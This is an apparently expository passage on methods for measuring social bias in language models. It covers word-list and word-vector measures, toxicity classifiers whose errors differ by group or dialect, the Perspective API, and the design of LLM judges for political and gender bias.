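A longer list helps only if the new words are as good as the old ones. Suppose an evaluator expands the list automatically, and half of the resulting words are off-target. The on-target words still have a mean difference of +0.2, but the off-target words have a mean of −0.3, perhaps because many of them concern sport. A list of 100 words then has an expected total of −5 and a 69% chance of the wrong sign. With 1,000 words the chance rises to 94%, because adding words averages out the random error but not the error that the off-target words share.

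Synonyms also add less information than unrelated words would, because similar words tend to appear in similar contexts. If the differences for any two words on a list have a correlation of ρ, then n words give only as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent words. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 words give about as much information as 9 independent ones. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of getting the wrong sign from 2% to 27%, and adding more words can't bring it below 26%.

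In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) rapidly expanded a list of terms that reflect South Asian stereotypes about gender, religion, marriage and children. They took 301 terms from research literature and added synonyms by hand to reach 342. Software then proposed more synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and kept those whose word vectors were similar enough. This automatic step supplied 63% of the final 923 terms.

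Rinki and colleagues checked some of the results of this step. They had listed "Orthodox" as a stereotype of Muslims, but it produced synonyms related to Judaism, so they replaced it with "traditional". They acknowledge that the similarity threshold may have let in other irrelevant terms.

They used the list to score English translations of text that a language model wrote in ten South Asian languages. In to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Bengali, the average bias score was 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men. It was also higher for Hindus (0.202) than for Muslims (0.153), whereas earlier English-language studies had found more bias against Muslims. Their main results all use the 923-term list, and they do not compare them with results from the 301-term or 342-term versions. The comparison would have taken little extra work, and it would be most useful for religion, where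 both the list and the direction of the difference changed from earlier studies. The list also includes positive terms such as "love", so a high score does not necessarily indicate hostility.

The list is also unbalanced, with 230 to 350 terms for each type of woman (a widowed Hindu mother, for example) and 130 to 230 for each type of man. This could account for some of the gender difference, although a sevenfold gap is hard to explain by the number of terms alone. Adding synonyms would not correct the imbalance, because synonyms for terms about women are mostly also about women. The literature that Rinki and colleagues reviewed described stereotypes about childless women but not about childless men, so their list has no terms for childless men. Yet one of the model's texts contained such a stereotype, that a divorced, childless Muslim man would have few interests or passions.

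### Evidence from word vectors

Most experiments that change the words use word vectors, not word counts. With word vectors, the evaluator has to choose words for the group ("she", "woman") as well as the concept, and either choice can change the sign of the result.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, reversed the sign of a Word Embedding Association Test result by changing the attribute words. The test scores each word by how much closer it lies to one set of attribute words than to another. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman".

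This contrived example exposes a weakness in the test. The test's effect size is the difference between the two words' scores divided by the standard deviation of those scores. With only two words, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible, however small the difference. The significance test reshuffles the words, and two words allow only two arrangements, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Published tests use longer lists, and the example does not show how often their results would reverse.

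Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement called RIPA, which measures how far a word's vector extends along the difference between the vectors of a pair such as "man" and "woman". They argued that the choice of pair should hardly matter as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, so "king" and "queen" would work about as well as "man" and "woman".

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News. They scored 320 professions with each of ten gender pairs. RIPA scored "surgeon" as male with the pair "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of professions were scored in the same direction with all ten pairs. The share was similar for a one-pair version of the Word Embedding Association Test and below 15%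 for a measure based on each word's nearest neighbours. The condition Ethayarajh and colleagues set for RIPA therefore seems to fail often in practice.

If the directions were random, only 0.2% of professions would have the same direction across all ten pairs, so the observed agreement shows that these measures contain some information. A profession with almost no gender association will change sign easily. But the changes were often large. On average, between 66% and 71% of switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation of scores in the general vocabulary. Small changes to the form of a word also affected the results. With "she" and "he", the one-pair association test scored "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. When "gal" and "guy" were capitalised, agreement with the lower-case results was barely above chance (0.03 out of 1).

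Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, tested a published list of eight employment words, including "salary", "office" and "career", in word vectors trained on US court decisions. The full list leaned towards men (−0.03), but part of it leaned towards women (+0.013). Both values are small compared with the standard deviation of 0.074 among common words, so neither result shows a clear difference.

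Baker Gillis then built new lists from the 500 most gendered words in the court decisions, and the employment score became −0.19. Every word on the new employment list came from the 250 words most typical of sentences about men, so the list was bound to lean towards men and the finding is weaker than it looks. An evaluator who wants to draw words from the replies should choose them in one half of the replies and measure the difference in the other. Even then, the result describes only the most skewed employment words, not employment words in general.

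### What averaging over several pairs can do

Zhang and colleagues tested one pair at a time, the shortest list possible. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan show the effect of combining pairs. They tested whether words with more masculine associations are more abstract. They averaged the seed pairs into a gender direction, placed thousands of words along it, and correlated the words' positions with people's ratings of how concrete the words are. A negative correlation means that more masculine words are more abstract.

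The estimates in the previous section, which hardly changed between five pairs and ten, are for Persian. Guilbeault and Desikan ran the same analysis in three other languages with large sets of ratings.

| Language | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | 5 pairs, leaving one out | Single pairs of nouns or adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | −0.194 | −0.208 | −0.170 to −0.188 | −0.299 to +0.131 |
| Dutch | −0.268 | −0.292 | −0.148 to −0.339 | −0.375 to +0.239 |
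| Estonian | −0.124 | −0.141 | −0.052 to −0.165 | −0.295 to +0.054 |
| Chinese | −0.111 | −0.193 | −0.040 to −0.168 | −0.332 to +0.139 |

Single pairs gave both positive and negative correlations in every language, but these sets of four, five or ten pairs always gave a negative one. This is good evidence that the correlation is negative, but its size is much less certain. In Chinese, five extra pairs nearly doubled the correlation, and leaving out "father" and "mother" weakened it to −0.040.

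The Dutch results also show why an ordinary confidence interval does not protect against a bad choice of seed words. The 95% interval is −0.279 to −0.256 with five word pairs, but +0.227 to +0.251 with only "man" and "vrouw" (woman). Both intervals are narrow because they account for chance variation among the 23,758 rated words but not for the choice of seed words. Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that "man" is misleading because Dutch speakers also use it to address people informally. The most "masculine" words in the single-pair analysis were colloquial terms for fools and idlers.

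Using five pairs does not guarantee a sound result either. A five-pair Dutch set that included pronouns gave +0.217, because "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". Averaging could not remove this ambiguity because several of the words shared it. Guilbeault and Desikan had left the pronouns out of their main set for this reason, and had chosen that set before looking at any results. The main result would be much less convincing if they had dropped the pronouns after seeing the +0.217. They also checked that the main set ranked the male word above the female one in 27 pairs not used as seeds.

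### Tests to run on a list

The simplest test is to leave out one word at a time, which takes only a subtraction if the evaluator has a table of per-word differences. In the warmth example without "patient", the total is −2. Leaving out "loyal" changes it to +1, and leaving out either "helpful" or "friendly" changes it to 0, so the sign is unreliable. The same test would have revealed the problem with "critical" in the pager study. It can miss a problem shared by several words, so the evaluator should also leave out whole groups, such as all the synonyms that came from one original word.

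Another test is to score many random sublists of each length. The eight warmth words have 70 sublists of four words, of which 24 have a positive total, 38 a negative total and 8 a total of zero. All but one of the 24 positive sublists contain "caring", which again shows how much the result depends on that word. For a longer list, a computer can draw 1,000 random sublists of each length. Agreement among sublists nearly as long as the full list is weak evidence, because they share almost all their words.

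Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, developed a version of this test for word vectors. They calculate a bias measure on a biased model and an unbiased one, using several subsets of a word list. If the results vary little and settle quickly as the subsets grow, the list is robust. If the two models get clearly different scores, the measure is probably accurate with that list. Someone testing a chatbot could similarly ask it for deliberately stereotyped letters as the biased case. For the unbiased case, they could shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" at random among real letters, which makes the expected difference zero.

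To put an interval on the result, the evaluator can resample the words as well as the replies. Each round has these steps:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the replies to each prompt together, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Draw words from the list in the same way.
3. Recalculate the average difference per word, counting a word twice if the draw included it twice.

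After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate interval. With the nine warmth words, about 35% of the rounds would leave out "patient" and about 26% would count it more than once, so the interval would be very wide. Because the list is so short, the interval would also be rough and probably still too narrow. If the interval from resampling only the replies excludes zero but the interval from resampling both replies and words does not, the evaluator should present the result as a finding about these particular words, not about warmth.

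Finally, the evaluator can plot the result against the length of the list. The vertical axis should show the average difference per word, because a total tends to grow with the number of words. One curve can show the range of results from random sublists, which should narrow as the sublists get longer. Another can show the result as words are added in the order they joined the list, starting with the original terms, then those added by hand, then the automatic ones. If the second curve drifts steadily or crosses zero when the automatic terms are added, those terms are probably measuring something else. In the warmth example, the average goes from +1 at four words to −0.25 at eight and −1.1 at nine. The evaluator should then publish the table of words and report that the letters call women "caring" more often and men "loyal" more often, without claiming that either group gets warmer letters.

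## Checking a trained classifier for errors that differ between groups

When a word list gives a strange result, the evaluator can look up which words caused it. A trained classifier has no word list to consult, and a single score rarely shows whether the classifier reacted to an insult or to the word "gay". The evaluator therefore has to measure how often the classifier makes mistakes on texts about each group.

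### From labelled examples to a bias result

Developers build a toxicity classifier by having people label thousands of texts and then adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Given a new text, the classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The raters looked for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments that would make someone leave a discussion.

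Sentiment classifiers learn from texts labelled positive or negative. Regard classifiers score how a text makes a particular person or group look, which sentiment can miss. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) built the first regard classifier in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. They had language models complete phrases such as "The woman worked as", replaced the group with "XYZ" so that it could not influence the labels, and ended up with 302 usable texts. They trained on 212 of these and kept 30 for the final test. The best classifier was right about 79% of the time, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The texts came from prompts about six groups, so the test had about five texts per group, far too few to show whether errors differed between groups.

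The evaluator then has to turn scores into a group difference, either by averaging each group's scores or by comparing the share of each group's texts that score above a cut-off, often 0.5. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) averages regard and toxicity scores for text from programming models. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the share of BOLD continuations that the classifier Toxic-BERT labels toxic. Dhamala and colleagues used a looser rule for BOLD itself, counting a text as toxic if any of six labels applied, including "obscene" and "insult".

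Evaluators who collect several replies to each prompt must also decide which ones to count. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) sampled 20 completions per prompt from GPT-2 and compared the toxicity of completions about different racial groups. Whether completions about a group scored as more or less toxic than those about European Americans could depend on how many of the most toxic completions the comparison included.

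### How unequal errors reverse the sign

With a cut-off, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags. Together with the true rate of toxic texts, they determine the rate that the evaluator observes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

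Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies about group A are toxic, and 8% of its replies about group B are. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic replies about each group, but it wrongly flags 3% of the harmless replies about A and 8% of those about B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 8% |
| Toxic replies flagged | 10% × 80% = 8.0% | 8% × 80% = 6.4% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 90% × 3% = 2.7% | 92% × 8% = 7.4% |
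| Observed rate | 10.7% | 13.8% |

The chatbot is more toxic about group A, but the evaluator reports that it is more toxic about group B. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the replies about group A and 91% of those about group B, so most people would call it good.

If the error rates are the same for both groups, this can't happen. Write p for the true rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The observed rate is then ps + (1 − p)f, or f + p(s − f), and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

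observed difference = (p for A − p for B) × (s − f)

Since s − f is normally less than 1, the difference shrinks. It keeps its sign as long as s is greater than f, meaning that the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3% for both groups, the true difference of 2 points becomes 1.5.

Because most replies are harmless, a difference between groups in the false-positive rate distorts the comparison more than an equal difference in sensitivity. In the example, a false-positive rate of 4.7% for group B instead of 3% would hide the true difference. The classifier's sensitivity for group A would have to fall from 80% to about 65% to hide it without any change in false positives. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check the harmless replies first when measuring a rare property such as toxicity.

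Moving the cut-off changes both error rates. If a stricter cut-off in the same example reduced sensitivity to 60% for both groups and the false-positive rates to 0.5% for A and 1% for B, the observed rates would be 6.5% for A and 5.7% for B, and the difference would have the right sign again. A stricter cut-off does not always help, because it may lower sensitivity more for one group than for the other. The evaluator should choose a main cut-off in advance and report the result at several others, because if the sign changes with the cut-off, the errors may differ between the groups.

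Classifier developers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the AUC, the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. A classifier with a high AUC can still make more errors on one group than on another. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. Its AUC was 0.93 within each group of comments, because it still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, but a single cut-off would wrongly flag many more of the comments with "short". *ROBBIE* (2023), a bias evaluation of large language models, cites an AUC of up to 97.7% for the English classifiers in Jigsaw's Perspective API, a text-scoring service, but these classifiers could still have large differences in false positives between groups.

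### Words that name a group

Dixon and colleagues reported the best-known early example of differential error. Early versions of their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

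Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms to the training data reduced the total deviation in false-positive rates across 51 identity terms by 29%, and hardly changed the AUC on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms and not from having more data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version of Perspective also reduced the problem without eliminating it.

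More recent tools still have the problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and also missed veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A classifier can therefore make both kinds of error for the same group, and which kind affects a bias result more depends on how much veiled hostility the language model's replies contain.

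### The swap test

An evaluator can look for this problem without any human labels. The swap test replaces only the group term in a text, scores both versions with the same classifier and compares the scores:

swap effect = average of (score with A's term − score with B's term)

Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this idea into a metric. In their example, toxicity classifiers flagged "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight". Changing a person's name can also change the score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna". A sentiment model ranked the two sentences in the opposite order, scoring the one about Rihanna as more negative (−0.60 against −0.30).

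An evaluator testing a classifier for a chatbot study should swap group terms in the chatbot's own replies, using replies about both groups, and change pronouns along with names. If the replies about women score 0.04 higher than the replies about men, and swapping the gender terms in a fixed set of replies produces a gap of 0.03, most of the difference may come from the classifier. If the study uses a cut-off to turn scores into labels, the evaluator should also count how many texts change label in each direction.

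Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, ran a swap test on four instruments that evaluators use to score open-ended text. They took sentences from a dataset of stereotypes and presented each as the view of a group, as in "Females usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic". They then changed only the group holding the view. The table shows the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups in each category. VADER is the word-list tool described earlier, DistilBERT is a sentiment classifier and Detoxify is a toxicity classifier.

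| Groups compared | VADER | DistilBERT | Detoxify | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (3) | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Profession (5) | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Race (3) | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.032 |
| Religion (4) | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.163 |

Detoxify gave an average toxicity of 0.267 to sentences beginning with "Blacks" and 0.096 to those beginning with "Whites". The regard classifier's largest gap was between atheists (0.673 negative) and Christians (0.510). Demchak and colleagues call the regard classifier the most biased of the four, but their figures support this only for religion. For race, Detoxify's gap was about five times as large as the regard classifier's. VADER's near-perfect record is less impressive because a word list cannot score a group term it does not contain.

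These gaps are large enough to make an unbiased model appear biased, but their exact size may differ for other text. "Blacks" as a plural noun can sound rude, which may account for some of Detoxify's score. The sentences also attribute opinions to a group, whereas a chatbot's replies more often describe a person.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) used matched template sentences and found no reliable gender or racial gap in Perspective's toxicity scores, a very small gap in regard scores, and a moderate one in sentiment scores. Finding no gender gap in a classifier's scores doesn't show that the classifier is reliable for sexual orientation.

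If the correct label is known, a swap test can also show which kind of error differs between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four language models to label hate speech in 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the same seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%. Yet one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The first model often described such a statement as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the identical sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap.

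The effect of such a gap on a measured rate depends on how common hate is, as the formula above shows. If 10% of texts are hateful, a miss rate 8.3 percentage points higher lowers the observed rate by only 0.8 points.

Wang and Song also found that some differences in false positives between groups came from the test sentences. One model flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of its false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. This helps explain the difference, but the errors can still distort a bias score. If real replies about one group contain more reclaimed slurs, that group's false-positive rate will be higher in practice, regardless of the results on identical templates.

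The swap test detects only errors that the group term triggers. It also assumes that the right score stays the same after the swap, which is reasonable for most insults but often false for stereotyping. For example, "The women stayed behind to cook" repeats a stereotype, but it no longer does if "women" is changed to "men". Two equal scores can also both be wrong, so estimating and correcting for the actual error rates requires human labels.

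### Dialect

Dialect affects the whole wording of a text, so an evaluator cannot change it by swapping a single term. It matters for chatbots because an evaluator may write prompts in different dialects and the chatbot may reply in the same dialect as the prompt.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) show that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second as harmless. They also trained classifiers on two widely used sets of tweets. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in White-aligned English.

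Checking only accuracy on the first set would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the classifier was right more often on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). More than three quarters of the tweets in that set were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could flag nearly every tweet in a dialect and still be right most of the time.

The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. When other workers also saw an estimate of the tweet's dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. The researchers also told these workers that some words are less toxic when minority speakers use them, so the workers were partly following advice. If the original labels overstate offence in one dialect, some of the classifier's false positives count as correct, and the true gap between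 dialects may be larger than the measured one.

The evidence from unlabelled tweets is weaker. Classifiers flagged African American English about twice as often in these tweets, but treating this as error assumes that the dialects contain equal amounts of offensive speech, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Perspective's scores correlated only slightly with African American English in a random sample of tweets (0.056), but much more strongly in the two labelled sets (0.310 and 0.453).

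*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard English at every cut-off except the extremes, so changing the cut-off between those extremes would not have removed the difference.

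### The Perspective API

Perspective illustrates the risk of a whole field relying on a classifier it does not control. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it for free. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 mainly compared it with other systems, and 18 critiqued it. Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model, which hides any error common to both steps.

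Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without always telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 that Perspective had first scored by 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark less than a year old. The rescoring changed the rank of 24 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place although its text had not changed.

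A researcher who scored a new model in 2023 and compared it with published scores from 2020 would probably have found an improvement even if the models were equally toxic. A measured difference between groups is more reliable if the evaluator scores all the replies at the same time, because the same version of the classifier scores every text. But retraining can change the classifier's errors more for one group than for another, so a racial gap measured in 2019 is not comparable with one measured in 2024.

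Hartmann and colleagues describe other problems with Perspective that affect bias scores. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so it ignored most of a long chatbot reply. A score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of people would find a text toxic. Researchers also often chose cut-offs without reporting them. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nobody outside Jigsaw could trace the causes of such disparities, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the data.

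According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again or score a new model's output on the same scale. Old results will still record what one version of Perspective returned on one date, but many papers do not give the date.

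Hartmann and colleagues have preserved what they can by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Someone who builds a replacement can score the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, though agreement would not show that either is right. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that anyone can download in a fixed version. If researchers use an LLM judge instead, they should publish its settings and instructions.

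They also set out ten requirements for a successor. The technical ones include a fixed version for every result, a clear statement of what the tool measures, and separate validation for each language. The others concern who runs the tool, which should be independent of the models it evaluates, open to outside audit, and funded by several institutions so that no single one can close it. In their view, no existing classifier meets even the first two technical requirements at once. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and may have inherited some of the same errors.

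An unchanging version of Perspective would have prevented the changes in the HELM ranking, but it would also have repeated the same differential error every time. Before the service closes, evaluators who need to defend Perspective results can still address both problems by rescoring all their replies in one batch, scoring copies with the group terms swapped, and saving every text and score with the date.

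## Designing an LLM judge to score bias

Only Jigsaw could change what Perspective measured, but an evaluator can change what an LLM judge measures by editing its prompt. This makes a judge quick to build, but every detail of the prompt becomes part of the instrument. The evaluator has to decide how to define bias, whether the judge scores replies singly or in pairs, what form its answer takes, whether it can see which group a reply is about, whether it gives reasons before answering, and which model to use.

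### Two tests of political bias

Two AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, made very different decisions when they built judges to measure political bias in chatbots.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the charged liberal prompt is a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one is a call to use the military against an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without a valid reason.

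Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. It also judges whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether they refuse the request.

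| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of bias | Five kinds of biased behaviour | Unequal treatment of two sides, plus two further measures |
| What the judge scores | One reply | A pair of replies |
| Result | 0 to 1, lower is better | Percentage, higher is better for even-handedness |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Published instructions | Simplified version | Full text |

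OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. This percentage is hard to interpret because even the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. If an ideal answer scores 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 lowers the score by 30% but removes 60% of the avoidable bias.

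On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Axios' article on the test, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors. Both results can be true because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models, and the two judges measured different things.

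Neither main score shows the direction of bias. A score of 66% does not show which side got the better replies, and a chatbot could argue both sides equally well but still lean one way when a user insists that it choose. OpenAI compared results by type of prompt and found that its models were least objective in response to charged liberal prompts. The models may treat the two sides differently, but the liberal and conservative prompts are not exact counterparts, so the liberal ones may be more provocative.

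### Write a definition that different judges read alike

Anthropic found an ambiguity in its definition of even-handedness when it had GPT-5 rescore a sample of 250 prompts. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one reply only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also rated some pairs as even-handed when one side got clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude rated such pairs as uneven.

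The graders differed most on Llama 4, so its very low score may depend partly on how a judge interprets "even-handed". The disagreement could also be partly technical, because Anthropic could not apply exactly the same cut-off to both graders. It took Claude's grades from the probabilities of its next token (a word or part of a word), but GPT-5's were not available.

The definition should cover such cases, for example by stating that a pair is uneven if only one reply attempts the task. An evaluator can find them by having two different models score the same 50 replies and reading the ones on which the models disagree. Other people can run the same check using the prompts and instructions in the test's public repository, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

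A judge may not follow even a clear definition. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from these criteria, a statistical model should be able to predict it from the five scores. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning on and about 90% with it off.

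These figures probably overstate how far the judges strayed. Their instructions were to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, and a statistical model with fixed weights cannot capture weights that change between questions. But the judges also hardly distinguished between the criteria. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, even though being concise does not make an answer safe.

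A bias judge with several criteria could have the same problem. If it gives a reply high scores for both stereotyping and condescension, it may have formed one general impression and reported it twice. The evaluator should check the correlations between criteria before presenting them as separate findings. It is also safer to have a program calculate the overall score from the criteria by a fixed rule than to ask the judge for one. (Feuer and colleagues found that scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores a lot but kept the order of the models, so this decision also has to stay the same throughout a study.)

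### Score one reply or a matched pair

A judge that compares the replies to a pair of prompts can detect small differences, such as three paragraphs of argument for one side and a bulleted list for the other. If it scored the replies separately, it might give both a 1 out of 4. Pairing also keeps differences between topics from affecting the comparison, because both replies are on the same topic.

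But scoring replies in pairs has drawbacks. A paired score, like any group difference, misses bias that is the same on both sides. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of groups, since seven groups need seven separate scores for each prompt but form 21 pairs. Real conversations also rarely have a matched counterpart. OpenAI's judge scores single replies, so OpenAI could run it on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias, a figure that is low partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

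The order of the replies can also affect a paired score, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, did this in a study of 13 language models. They asked for persuasive messages and arguments with prompts that differed only in whether the recipient was female or male. GPT-4o then compared each pair of replies on 19 features, such as politeness and directness, using a scale from −3 to 3. The final score for each feature was:

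score = ½ × (score with the woman's reply first − score with the man's reply first)

Suppose a positive score means the reply shown first is warmer. The woman's reply is warmer by 1 point, but the judge also adds 1 point to whichever reply comes first. It then returns +2 when the woman's reply comes first and 0 when it comes second, so the formula gives ½ × (2 − 0) = +1, the correct difference.

All 13 models used a more affectionate, communal style for women and a more direct, assertive style for men. People who compared replies from one of the models saw the same broad pattern.

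### Yes-or-no labels

Yes-or-no labels are easy to count, but models often favour one answer regardless of the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many models say "yes" more often when the question invites agreement, and that replacing a word with its opposite is especially likely to make their answers inconsistent.

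An evaluator therefore cannot assume which way a judge leans, but can measure it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures the lean by varying the question and the order of the options independently. For a bias judge, the questions could be "Is this reply biased?" and "Is this reply free of bias?" The table shows invented results for one set of replies.

| Share of replies judged biased | "Yes" means biased | "No" means biased | Difference |
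|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" printed first | 30% | 50% | −20 |
| "No" printed first | 38% | 46% | −8 |

The effect of the word is the average of the two differences, −14 points, so this judge favours "no". The effect of position is half the gap between them, (−20 − (−8)) ÷ 2 = −6 points, so it also favours the option printed second. Averaging all four cells removes these effects and gives an estimate of 41%. Using only the most natural version, in the top left cell, would have given 30%.

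*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* covers ten recent models in 23 configurations, with 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined effect of −0.91, with −0.70 from the answer word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unaffected, at −0.08. But when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it preferred the affirmative answer (+0.42), whichever letter stood for that answer. Rewording the question and reversing the options would not have revealed this preference.

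The exact numbers may not apply to bias judges, because answering a moral dilemma is a different task from labelling a reply. The effects were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it clearly favoured one side. Similarly, a bias judge would probably recognise a crude insult however the evaluator phrased the question, but its labels for subtle stereotypes could depend on the phrasing. If one group's replies contain more borderline cases, the judge's lean will distort that group's score more.

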